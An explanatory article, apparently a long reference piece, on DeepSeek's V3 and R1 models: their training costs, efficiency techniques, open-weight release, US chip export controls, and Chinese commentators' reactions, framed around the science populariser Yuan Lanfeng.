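# Yuan Lanfeng on DeepSeek and the China-US AI Rivalry

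## Who Yuan Lanfeng is and what Yuan said about DeepSeek

Yuan Lanfeng (袁岚峰) is a chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei and a well-known science populariser. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, released V3 and R1, two models that came close to the best American systems then available. The releases started an argument, in China and abroad, over how much money and how many advanced chips a leading AI model needs, and whether the United States could still hold back Chinese AI by refusing to sell China those chips.

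No article, transcript or quotation in which Yuan discusses DeepSeek has come to light, nor has any dated remark by Yuan on AI or chips in general. Yuan may well have commented without it turning up in a search, because much of Yuan's output is video, which leaves little searchable text. But Yuan's reputation for explaining Chinese technology is not evidence of what Yuan thinks of DeepSeek. Other Chinese scientists and columnists published their views of it in early 2025, so their claims can be tested.

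### Yuan's research and public work

Yuan received a doctorate in chemistry from USTC in 2001, did postdoctoral research at Cornell and then Princeton, and returned to USTC in 2006 as an associate researcher at a national research centre for materials science at the microscopic scale. According to USTC's *YUAN Lanfeng Wins the Award of Popular Science Communicator* (2019), Yuan's dissertation made a list of the hundred best in 2004. Yuan's research is in theoretical chemistry. *Theoretical Investigations on Graphite Oxide Immersed in Water or Methanol* (Yuan, 2014), for example, studies a layered carbon material in two common liquids. None of this work is in computer science, so on AI Yuan would be speaking as a trained scientist who explains other people's fields.

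Yuan began explaining science in 2015, more or less by accident, with an article about quantum information on the microblogging site Weibo. Chinese researchers had just made a breakthrough in the field, which uses quantum states to send and process data. The press wrote a great deal about the breakthrough without explaining it clearly, Yuan told Shine in *Talk show makes science simple*, and the article supplied the missing explanation. By January 2019 Yuan had close to two million followers on Weibo.

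Yuan also helped publicise the Big Bell Test, an experiment that nine institutions around the world ran in 2016. A Bell test checks whether linked particles behave as quantum theory predicts, and it works only if nobody can foresee which measurement comes next. To make the measurements unpredictable, the experiment needed large numbers of volunteers to produce random numbers online. USTC's news centre recruited volunteers in China. Yuan wrote an article about the test for the messaging platform WeChat, then hosted the Chinese leg of a worldwide video broadcast. USTC, which is praising its own employee, credits that commentary with drawing in hundreds of thousands of people. The experiment collected enough data, and its results appeared in *Nature*.

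In 2018 Yuan moved into video and, with a studio, launched the series 科技袁人, which the university translates as "Yuan Technology". Shine describes what is evidently the same series as a talk show on the platforms Bilibili and Douyin, with three new episodes a week. Some episodes covered topics in the news, such as the first picture of a black hole.

The university announced in January 2019 that the programme had drawn more than 10 billion views. Shine reported more than 150 million in just under a year, and its article must be later because it mentions the black hole picture, which astronomers published in April 2019. A running total cannot shrink, so one figure is wrong. With three episodes a week, or about 156 a year, 150 million views would mean roughly a million per episode, which is a hit, while 10 billion would mean some 64 million, which is not believable for a programme about physics.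 The larger number may be a translation error, since Chinese uses units of ten thousand and a hundred million for large numbers.

On 16 January 2019, the organisers of an annual science communication award named Yuan a "Popular Science Star" of 2018. The organisers were the China Association for Science and Technology, the national body for scientists, and the press of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. They looked for national influence and material that was authoritative and easy to follow.

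### V3, R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer (幻方量化), an algorithmic trading fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had built up. The fund's assets exceeded 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at one point in August 2021, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 to build large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The company took no money from well-known investors. Liang said his rule was to ask nobody for help and to pay for new ventures with what the old ones earned.

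In May 2024 DeepSeek's V2 model was good and cheap enough to start a price war, and China's technology giants cut their prices in response. This seems to conflict with *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. Perhaps both are true, and insiders thought of DeepSeek as cheap but not yet as good.

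That changed in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 with a 53-page technical report that Liang co-authored. The stated training cost of $5.576 million was soon quoted around the world. V3 is an ordinary language model, meaning it answers straight away.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Matt Sheehan, an analyst interviewed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), pointed out that the method was still fairly new and that OpenAI had pioneered it the year before. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, put R1 on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and V3 on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price. On that reading, DeepSeek had caught up with products already on the market but had not overtaken them.

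Coverage of the releases also refers often to open weights and export controls. DeepSeek published its models with open weights, so others could download, run and modify the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that by March 2026 most Chinese labs published both weights and source code, and that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) describes their purpose as impeding China's progress in AI.

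R1 came out on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes. It drew little attention outside the industry for a week. But by Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's phone app had passed ChatGPT to rank first in the iPhone app stores of Australia, Canada, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?*. The Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW reported the news that day under a headline that included the question "Who on earth is DeepSeek?" (*苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣？*, 2025).

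On the same Monday, shares in Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The technology writer Mitch Leslie put the loss at $589 billion, the largest any company had suffered in one day. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also fell, as did power companies. Constellation Energy, the biggest owner of nuclear plants in the United States, lost 20%.

Power shares fell too, because investors had been counting on AI data centres to buy enormous amounts of electricity as well as chips, and a model that seemed to need far less of both put that demand in doubt.

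The crash came oddly late, though, since V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. Over that last weekend, more people heard about the models but the models themselves didn't change, so the crash is better evidence of sudden attention than of any new technical fact. Investors also quickly reconsidered, though only in part. Mok records that Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day, which, from the lower price, recovered somewhat under half of the 17% loss.

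### What Chinese scientists and columnists concluded

On 26 January, the day before the crash, the venture capital firm Shixiang gathered dozens of AI researchers and investors behind closed doors to discuss DeepSeek. Schneider and colleagues, who translated the meeting notes, say that Chinese researchers and media, like the Americans, were asking who this company was and how they should feel about it.

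The public mood was less careful. In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, Afra describes a revival on Chinese social media of the idea of *guoyun* (国运), or national destiny, with DeepSeek seen as the sign that China's moment had come. Prominent Americans fed this idea when Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, called it "earth-shattering". Afra also reports that the most popular use of the new model on Chinese social media was telling fortunes from people's birth dates.

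The computer scientist Li Guojie gave a scholarly version of the triumphant reading in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek") (Li, 2025). Li argued that DeepSeek had broken the superstitions that AI can only be developed with huge computing power and huge spending, and that whoever makes the most advanced chips will dominate AI. Li also wrote that Chinese technology companies had gone from "chasers" to "rule-changers".

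Li's opening evidence for this is mostly about impact. DeepSeek gained 100 million users in seven days, which Li calls a world record, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, and foreign companies hurried to offer the model, with Microsoft the first to put R1 on its cloud service. These facts show that DeepSeek mattered, but they are weak support for a claim about what AI development requires. Investors can misjudge a technology, and these partly reversed themselves within a day. A cloud company earns money by running whatever its customers ask for, so Microsoft's decision suggests demand for R1 but is little evidence of whose research leads.

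Li's article also qualifies its argument by leaving a role for computing power. Li foresees a new period in which better algorithms and model designs come first, with close attention to data, and developers still increase computing power, but only "rationally". Li also asks whether the scaling law (the observed pattern in which models improve steadily as their makers add computing power and data) has reached its ceiling, and whether China should aim for more computing power or for more results from each unit of it. Someone who thought chips no longer mattered would have no reason to ask. The article ends with proposals for making China self-reliant in AI, which also assumes that China was not there yet.

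The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo was more interested in the people who made the models than in the models themselves. In *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, an interview translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Poo praised DeepSeek's small teams of young, ambitious researchers who work largely without supervision, and proposed academic scholarships based on the same approach. Poo said China needs scientists who want to "catch big fish" more than those who fish for pleasure. Poo also predicted that language models and brain-inspired approaches to AI would converge within five years.

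The proposal is attractive, but it draws on one company, whose researchers had financial backing that a scholarship does not provide. Liang's fund had made a great deal of money, and Liang was willing to spend it without answering to outside investors. Young teams with the same freedom but no computing budget might have produced very little. We cannot tell from DeepSeek's success whether the freedom or the money was responsible.

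Xiong Jie and Sérgio Amadeu, columnists for the Chinese news and opinion site Guancha, asked why a company would give such a model away. Xiong and Amadeu, in *DeepSeek为什么要开源?* ("Why did DeepSeek go open source?"), published in February 2025, treat the decision as a possible move in a contest for leadership. The country that leads in a technology, they argue, gains commercially, but it also shapes global standards and regulations, strengthens its own security and steers the technology toward its own social and political goals. They hold that the United States leads at present, through a handful of large companies that control the resources deep learning depends on, above all computing power. Publishing a strong model loosens that control, because others can then build on it without paying for the original training. (An editor's note adds that DeepSeek itself translated the article into Chinese,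 with staff polishing the result.)

This explains how an open release could serve China, but it does not show that DeepSeek intended this. A young company with few customers abroad has ordinary reasons to publish its work, since a free download is good advertising and outside developers improve what they use.

In *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* ("Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development"), Wu Yanjun (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, links DeepSeek's low costs to its open release. Wu credits DeepSeek with making models cheap to train and run, which weakens the hold of whoever controls the best chips, and with publishing its whole range of models so that users can install them on their own machines. Wu's argument moves from "using software to make up for hardware" to the spread of the models through open source, and then to a preference for building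 a community of users and developers around them. A cheap model that stayed on DeepSeek's servers would have saved money for DeepSeek and its customers. Once the weights were public, hospitals and factories with modest equipment could also run the model, as could DeepSeek's competitors.

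## What the low training cost and the open release amounted to

Chinese commentators in early 2025 praised DeepSeek above all for training its models cheaply and giving them away. Mu-ming Poo told Liberation Daily that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had cost surprisingly little compared with the leading models. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* recounts that party publicists in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, worked through the New Year holiday to publish a commentary on 28 January that named open source as the company's greatest strength. Yuan's view of either point is unknown. Both claims are accurate, but only in a narrower form than the version that spread worldwide.

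### Where the $5.576 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the famous training cost by multiplying the GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) in the final training run by $2, the assumed hourly rent for an H800. The H800 is an Nvidia chip made for China, with slower links between chips.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
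| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (teaching it to answer usefully) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run would take about 57 days. The rent is notional, because DeepSeek owned the cluster, but it is a fair guess. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the cloud company RunPod charged $2.49 to $2.69 an hour in April 2026 for an H100, the version of the chip with faster links. At those prices, V3's run would cost between $6.9 million and $7.5 million.

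The hours matter more, and a rough calculation can test them. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter in use and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The pre-training hours come to 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H800 at roughly 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35% of the 16-bit rating, or 17% of the 8-bit one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller count of 250 billion operations per token, which raises the estimated speed to 386 trillion, or 39% of the 16-bit rating. Large, well-run training jobs commonly reach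 between a third and a half, so the hours are believable.

If DeepSeek had hidden most of its chip time, the hours it reported would have implied a speed that the chips could not reach. This check is weaker because it relies on DeepSeek's own count of the training tokens, though anyone can count V3's parameters because the weights are public.

DeepSeek also stated, in the same paragraph as the total, that it had left out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. In one such experiment, before relying on 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek trained a model of about V2's size on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. Assuming the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for V2, and the speed V3's run reached, training the two models would have taken some 220,000 GPU-hours and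 cost about $450,000, or 8% of the headline figure.

The sum also excludes salaries, data collection and failed attempts, and the notional rent covers the chips only for the final run. Even V3's small post-training cost depended on another project, since DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to produce reasoning examples for V3. The five thousand hours counted for post-training would not have been enough to train that model too, if it took anything like as long as R1.

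DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost later, in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. According to the supplement, DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each, the figure in ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the model produced by V3's pre-training, so anyone starting from nothing would have to pay for both, about $5.9 million in total.

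People have mixed up the two training costs. HKU Business School's *DeepSeek与OpenAI的攻防战创建全球AI新秩序* ("The contest between DeepSeek and OpenAI creates a new global AI order") gives V3's $5.57 million as the cost of R1. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes the opposite mistake, giving $300,000 as the cost of making the whole model.

Comparisons with American models are even less reliable. The HKU article puts DeepSeek's cost at 5% of GPT-4's, while *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a ratio of one fiftieth for "comparable" models. Those ratios imply that the rival models cost about $110 million and $280 million, respectively. The ratio can more than double depending on the rival chosen, and it is of little use unless both costs cover the same things.

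### How DeepSeek cut the computing

Most of the saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token, or piece of text. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of them every time. DeepSeek divided large parts of V3's network into many small sub-networks, called experts. A router picks the eight experts that best match each token, and one shared expert handles every token. V3 uses about 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

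V3 uses 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters, according to Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek. Pre-training a model like Meta's on V3's data, at the same speed per chip, would have taken DeepSeek about 26 million GPU-hours and cost about $52 million instead of $5.3 million.

The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between them, and DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as computation. That would be a problem on any chip, and it is worse on one with deliberately slow links. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. It also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch of data while another is in transit.

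The router can also cause waste if it sends too many tokens to a few experts and leaves the rest idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's selection score. After every training step, the system lowers this number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it slightly for idle ones. The number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their output counts.

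DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and which the chip can in theory process twice as fast. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so scaling the numbers to fit one unusually large value can round away the differences among the rest. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time, so that an outlier reduces the precision of only its own group.

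The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, and in one of DeepSeek's tests the resulting error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, the engineers moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention mechanism, at higher precision. In the trial runs, the 8-bit models' training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions'. The final run still averaged less than half the chip's rated 16-bit speed, so part of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic probably just made up for delays elsewhere.

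Compressed attention memory mostly saves money after training, when people use the model. As a language model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. V3 stores one much shorter list per token and reconstructs what it needs from that. Zhao and colleagues put the memory at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the large Llama model. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the maximum for V3, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

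R1's training benefited as well, because it consisted largely of writing long answers. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them against the known solution. Each answer then received a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

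Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method needs neither human-written reasoning to copy nor the second large network that older methods train to judge answers. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek put the cost of the chip time at roughly $200,000.

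Little of this was new in principle. Both the mixture of experts and the compressed memory were already in V2, and other companies had built mixtures of experts before that. DeepSeek could claim a first in using 8-bit training on a model this large. Wu Wenjun and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek 技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势* ("DeepSeek's technical innovation and trends in general AI"), stress how thoroughly DeepSeek tuned every part of training to fairly limited hardware, which seems the right emphasis.

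### Total spending, falling costs and distillation

DeepSeek spent more than $5.6 million on developing the ability to train V3. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *DeepSeek, computing, and a victory for open-source over closed-source*, called the figure a fraction of V3's real cost and quoted DeepSeek's own list of what it excludes. Global Times' *The wisdom of openness* (2025) therefore presents the cost of one training run as the cost of a whole research programme when it says Chinese engineers developed the model for "only $6 million".

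DeepSeek never made that claim, though, and the cost of a final run is still useful to know. A competitor that already has the method, the staff and the chips can use it to estimate what a repeat would cost, but can infer almost nothing from it about the cost of developing the method.

DeepSeek's later fundraising gives some idea of what it costs to stay near the front. Liang once had a rule against asking anyone for money. In July 2026, Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) reported that DeepSeek had closed its first outside round at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang put in 20 billion. By November the total had reached 105.5 billion yuan, according to foreign press reports cited in Zhang Jingwei (2026), *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("Liang Wenfeng comes down the mountain: what is DeepSeek looking for?"). The money came too late to have paid for V3, but if DeepSeek had expected to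 keep up on a few million dollars per model, it would have had no reason to raise more than a thousand times as much.

A better objection is that costs were falling for everybody. The Geopolitechs essay argues that the computing needed for a given generation of models drops exponentially as methods improve and chips get cheaper, and that catching up always takes far less computing than going first. Participants in the closed-door meeting of 26 January also distinguished explorers from followers, according to the discussion Geopolitechs published in *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*. V3 was a follower in this sense, because it matched models already on sale.

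This makes V3 less impressive, but it is still an achievement. V3 needed about a tenth of the computing per token of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, released only five months earlier. The tenfold gap comes from V3's design, which Meta could also have chosen, rather than from five months of general progress.

The most damaging charge is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. In late January 2025 it told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. If the charge is true, the GPU-hour count for V3 is unchanged, but it leaves out work that OpenAI paid for and V3 learned from.

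In documents released with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying examples from other companies' models and that its success did not depend on rivals' output, Scientific American reported. R1-Zero's training partly supports them. The reward depended on correct answers and a required format, so this stage needed no examples from anyone.

It is harder to rule out that V3-Base learned from ChatGPT's output, because its training data are secret and text gathered from the web by 2024 would have contained plenty of ChatGPT's writing whether DeepSeek wanted it or not. The source of V3-Base's abilities also matters for R1 if *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* is right that reinforcement learning mainly selects among things a model can already do. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics would then have drawn on abilities already present in V3-Base.

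Anthropic made a more specific accusation in 2026. The *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, an annotated bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, summarizes Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its models. These totals don't show DeepSeek's share, nor do they establish what went into V3 or R1, which were more than a year old by then. But the accusation makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI's complaint as resentment of a competitor.

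### What DeepSeek gave away and what it kept

DeepSeek published the weights of both models. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. It also described its methods in unusual detail, including the learning rate and the number of answers per question. But it withheld the training data, and it described its in-house training software, HAI-LLM, without releasing the full code. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* therefore calls the models open weights rather than truly open source. Global Times was wrong to write that DeepSeek had made its training data transparent.

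An outsider could therefore run V3, modify it and learn from it, but could not rebuild it exactly or check what had gone into it. That is enough for most users. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server costing about $10,000. This supports Wu Yanjun's argument that institutions with modest equipment could install the models themselves. Researchers could also improve on DeepSeek's work cheaply. The DeepScaleR team reported spending about $4,500 on training its model, which built on one of the small models DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

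Yu Haoyuan, a columnist for Science and Technology Daily, wrote in *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation* (2025) that DeepSeek's open release lowered the barriers to using AI and showed China leading the technology's "global democratization". Xinmin Weekly described leaner technology and open sharing as together offering a way around American restrictions, on the grounds that Washington could neither completely stop the flow of hardware nor hold back better algorithms. *Open Source Success Drives Openness in the Global AI Race* (2025), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, put R1's price to users at one-fiftieth to one twenty-fifth of OpenAI's and described the release as pressure on other companies to open up.

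A traditional laboratory made V3 with its own staff and chips, and outsiders joined in afterwards. Xinmin Weekly therefore goes too far when it cites more than 20,000 code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, as a sign that the world's developers are replacing the traditional laboratory. Openness is also an odd strategy in a national contest, because the other side can read the papers too. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* points out that any curious developer could now build on DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, and that includes developers in California.

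The example spread in China. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, noted that the three highest-ranked open models all came from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax), while nearly all the leading American laboratories kept their models closed. DeepSeek also kept releasing its work. In September 2026 its Harness, a program that lets language models use tools and carry out tasks, collected 200,000 stars on GitHub in under three weeks, according to the columnist Chester in TMTPost. A star is roughly a "like", so the count measures enthusiasm better than use.

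Still, Chinese companies decide separately for each model whether to release its weights. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, and it cannot recall them now that people have downloaded them. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without releasing the weights, as it had done with earlier Max models. It gives away models that attract developers and charges for its best one.

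## Export controls and the argument that China is catching up

Yuan's most widely shared essay, whose title translates roughly as "How fast is China's scientific and technological strength accelerating toward America's?", ranks Chinese science as a whole and is not about language models. It was already well known in June 2019, four years before Liang founded DeepSeek. Its ranking is more cautious than many of the claims people later made about DeepSeek.

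### Yuan's ranking of Chinese science

Yang Dingmiao and Liu Fangqiang's *当科学家“走红” “科普网红”是如何炼成的* ("How a scientist becomes a science celebrity") quotes the essay's central claim that China's science and technology are at their highest point in history, and that China leads the second group of countries, behind only the United States.

The comparison with the past is not very informative, because almost any country that has escaped war and collapse does better science now than ever before. The ranking is more interesting because it puts China ahead of Germany, Japan and Britain, which many readers would not have accepted in the 2010s. But it also leaves the United States in a group of its own. The title is consistent with this, since a country can be gaining speed and still be far behind.

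Yang and Liu say the essay cites a great deal of authoritative data, which they don't name, but that people online kept disputing and mocking its conclusion. Yuan's colleagues liked it better, and many send it to anyone who asks how good Chinese science is. Yuan is advocating for Chinese scientists, who Yuan believes get far less credit from the public than they deserve, but also told Yang and Liu that the country needs assessments that neither belittle nor inflate its science.

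Yuan has described schooling as one of China's weaknesses. Zhang Zhihao (2020), in *袁岚峰呼吁加强中小学科学教育* ("Yuan Lanfeng calls for stronger science teaching in schools"), reports Yuan's complaint that education reforms tend to cut mathematics and science lessons because children find them abstract and difficult. Yuan thought this would damage the supply of good scientists. He wanted a curriculum that trains children to innovate and new ways to draw talented students into basic research.

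The ranking now seems to place China too low, at least in published research. China Daily's *China narrows scientific research lead held by United States* (2025) describes an annual report by two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the analytics firm Clarivate, based on highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024. China and the United States tied for first place across 11 broad fields, with the United States slightly ahead in overall performance. Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because researchers tend to cite their compatriots. A country can also publish excellent papers on semiconductors without being able to manufacture the best chips.

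A Chinese company that nearly matches the best American products is about what one would expect from a country in the position Yuan described. Others drew a much stronger conclusion from DeepSeek. They reasoned that American rules had kept the best chips from the company, that it had come close to the American frontier anyway, that the shortage had pushed its engineers into better methods, and that China could do what one company had done. Yuan is not on record asserting any of these four premises. They come from officials, newspapers and other scientists, and each is true only with qualifications.

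### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast in two respects. One was arithmetic, for which regulators multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it was handling, and set the limit at 4,800. The other was the chip's links to other chips, where the limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, scored just over the first limit and exactly met the second:

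312 trillion operations × 16 bits = 4,992

A chip had to reach both limits to fall under the rule, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the arithmetic alone. The H800, which it made for China in 2023, had links of 400 gigabytes a second, where the unrestricted H100 had 900. But it was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic that makes up most of AI training, and its score was more than three times the limit:

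990 trillion operations × 16 bits = 15,840

Washington closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for links. This barred sales to China of the H800, which Chinese companies had been able to buy for roughly seven months. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,370 and was poor for training, but its large, fast memory made it fairly good for running finished models. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

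DeepSeek also had older chips. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* says Liang took 10,000 Nvidia chips with him when he went into AI research. The number matches Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s that Liang's fund, High-Flyer, built in 2021 and that its engineers later described in a paper. The purchase was legal because the controls did not yet exist. It was also early. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a profile from the month DeepSeek got its name, Yu Lili (2023) describes a fund pressing on alone with large models while many start-ups were changing course or retreating.

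Estimates of DeepSeek's total chip stock differ on how much of it was legal. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought lawfully, but gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also arrived at about 50,000 chips, but it was counting the whole family of chips to which the H100 belongs. It estimated that there were some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest, and thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared them. On that estimate, most of the stock was legal. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

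V3's final training run still needed 2,048 H800s, or about 4% of the larger estimates. The other chips would have mattered for experiments and for serving customers. Export controls did make it harder for DeepSeek to get chips, but it trained its famous models on hardware that the 2022 rule allowed. Its success is good evidence that this rule was badly drawn. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 version, which would affect Chinese companies only as they came to need more chips than they had already bought.

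### How close R1 came to the American frontier

DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares the model with the version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024. All the scores are percentages.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
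| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 performed equally well in mathematics and programming. R1's lead on AIME was less than a fifth of one question, since that year's competition had 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. o1 was somewhat better at science and far better at recalling facts. This pattern fits R1's training, because practice at reasoning does not teach a model new facts.

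For this comparison, DeepSeek tested only R1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, explaining that OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. The two companies may have tested slightly differently, so gaps of less than a point mean nothing. Still, R1's weights were public, so anyone could repeat DeepSeek's tests, and the very many people who used the model in the following weeks did not find it to be a fraud.

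The choice of comparison model is a more serious problem. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced o3 and published scores well above R1's: 96.7% on AIME, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI did not put o3 on sale until April 2025, so a customer choosing a model in January could get about the same performance from either company, but a government wondering who was ahead in research should have looked at o3.

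### Whether the shortage helped

In January 2025 Brookings published the best-known American version of the idea that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovation. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's AI, because Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with limited computing. Global Times' *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025) drew a similar lesson for Beijing. (The phrase in the title was Washington's own, for guarding a few critical technologies very tightly.)

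Some of DeepSeek's choices clearly come from the H800's slow links. Large laboratories often split single layers of a model across several chips in a server, and the chips then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they avoided this in training because the H800's links made it inefficient, and they saved enough memory to do without it. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. This was clever, but it left about 15% fewer units for arithmetic.

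Other design choices had less to do with the export controls. Limiting each token to four servers reduces traffic between servers. That traffic travels over separate network equipment that Nvidia had not slowed down for China, so an American laboratory with H100s would have had the same reason to set the limit. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers helps on H100s as well as on the chips Nvidia made for China, and Google had built mixtures of experts without any shortage of chips.

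Liang himself told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. By his estimate, a Chinese company needed four times the computing power for the same result, while the United States was trying to limit how much it could get. Liang had an interest in complaining about the controls, but he was also well placed to judge what his engineers would have done with more chips.

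The two views can be reconciled. A laboratory's progress depends on how much computing power it has and how efficiently it uses it, and a shortage can improve efficiency but still slow the laboratory down overall. If controls halve a company's chip supply, they speed it up only if its engineers respond by getting more than twice as much out of each remaining chip, and only if they would not have found the same techniques anyway. Nobody has shown that this happened at DeepSeek. Every other Chinese laboratory faced the same rules, and none of them produced a model comparable to V3 in 2024. Scarcity may have given DeepSeek's engineers a reason to look for savings, but their ability to find them had other sources.

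### From one company to a country

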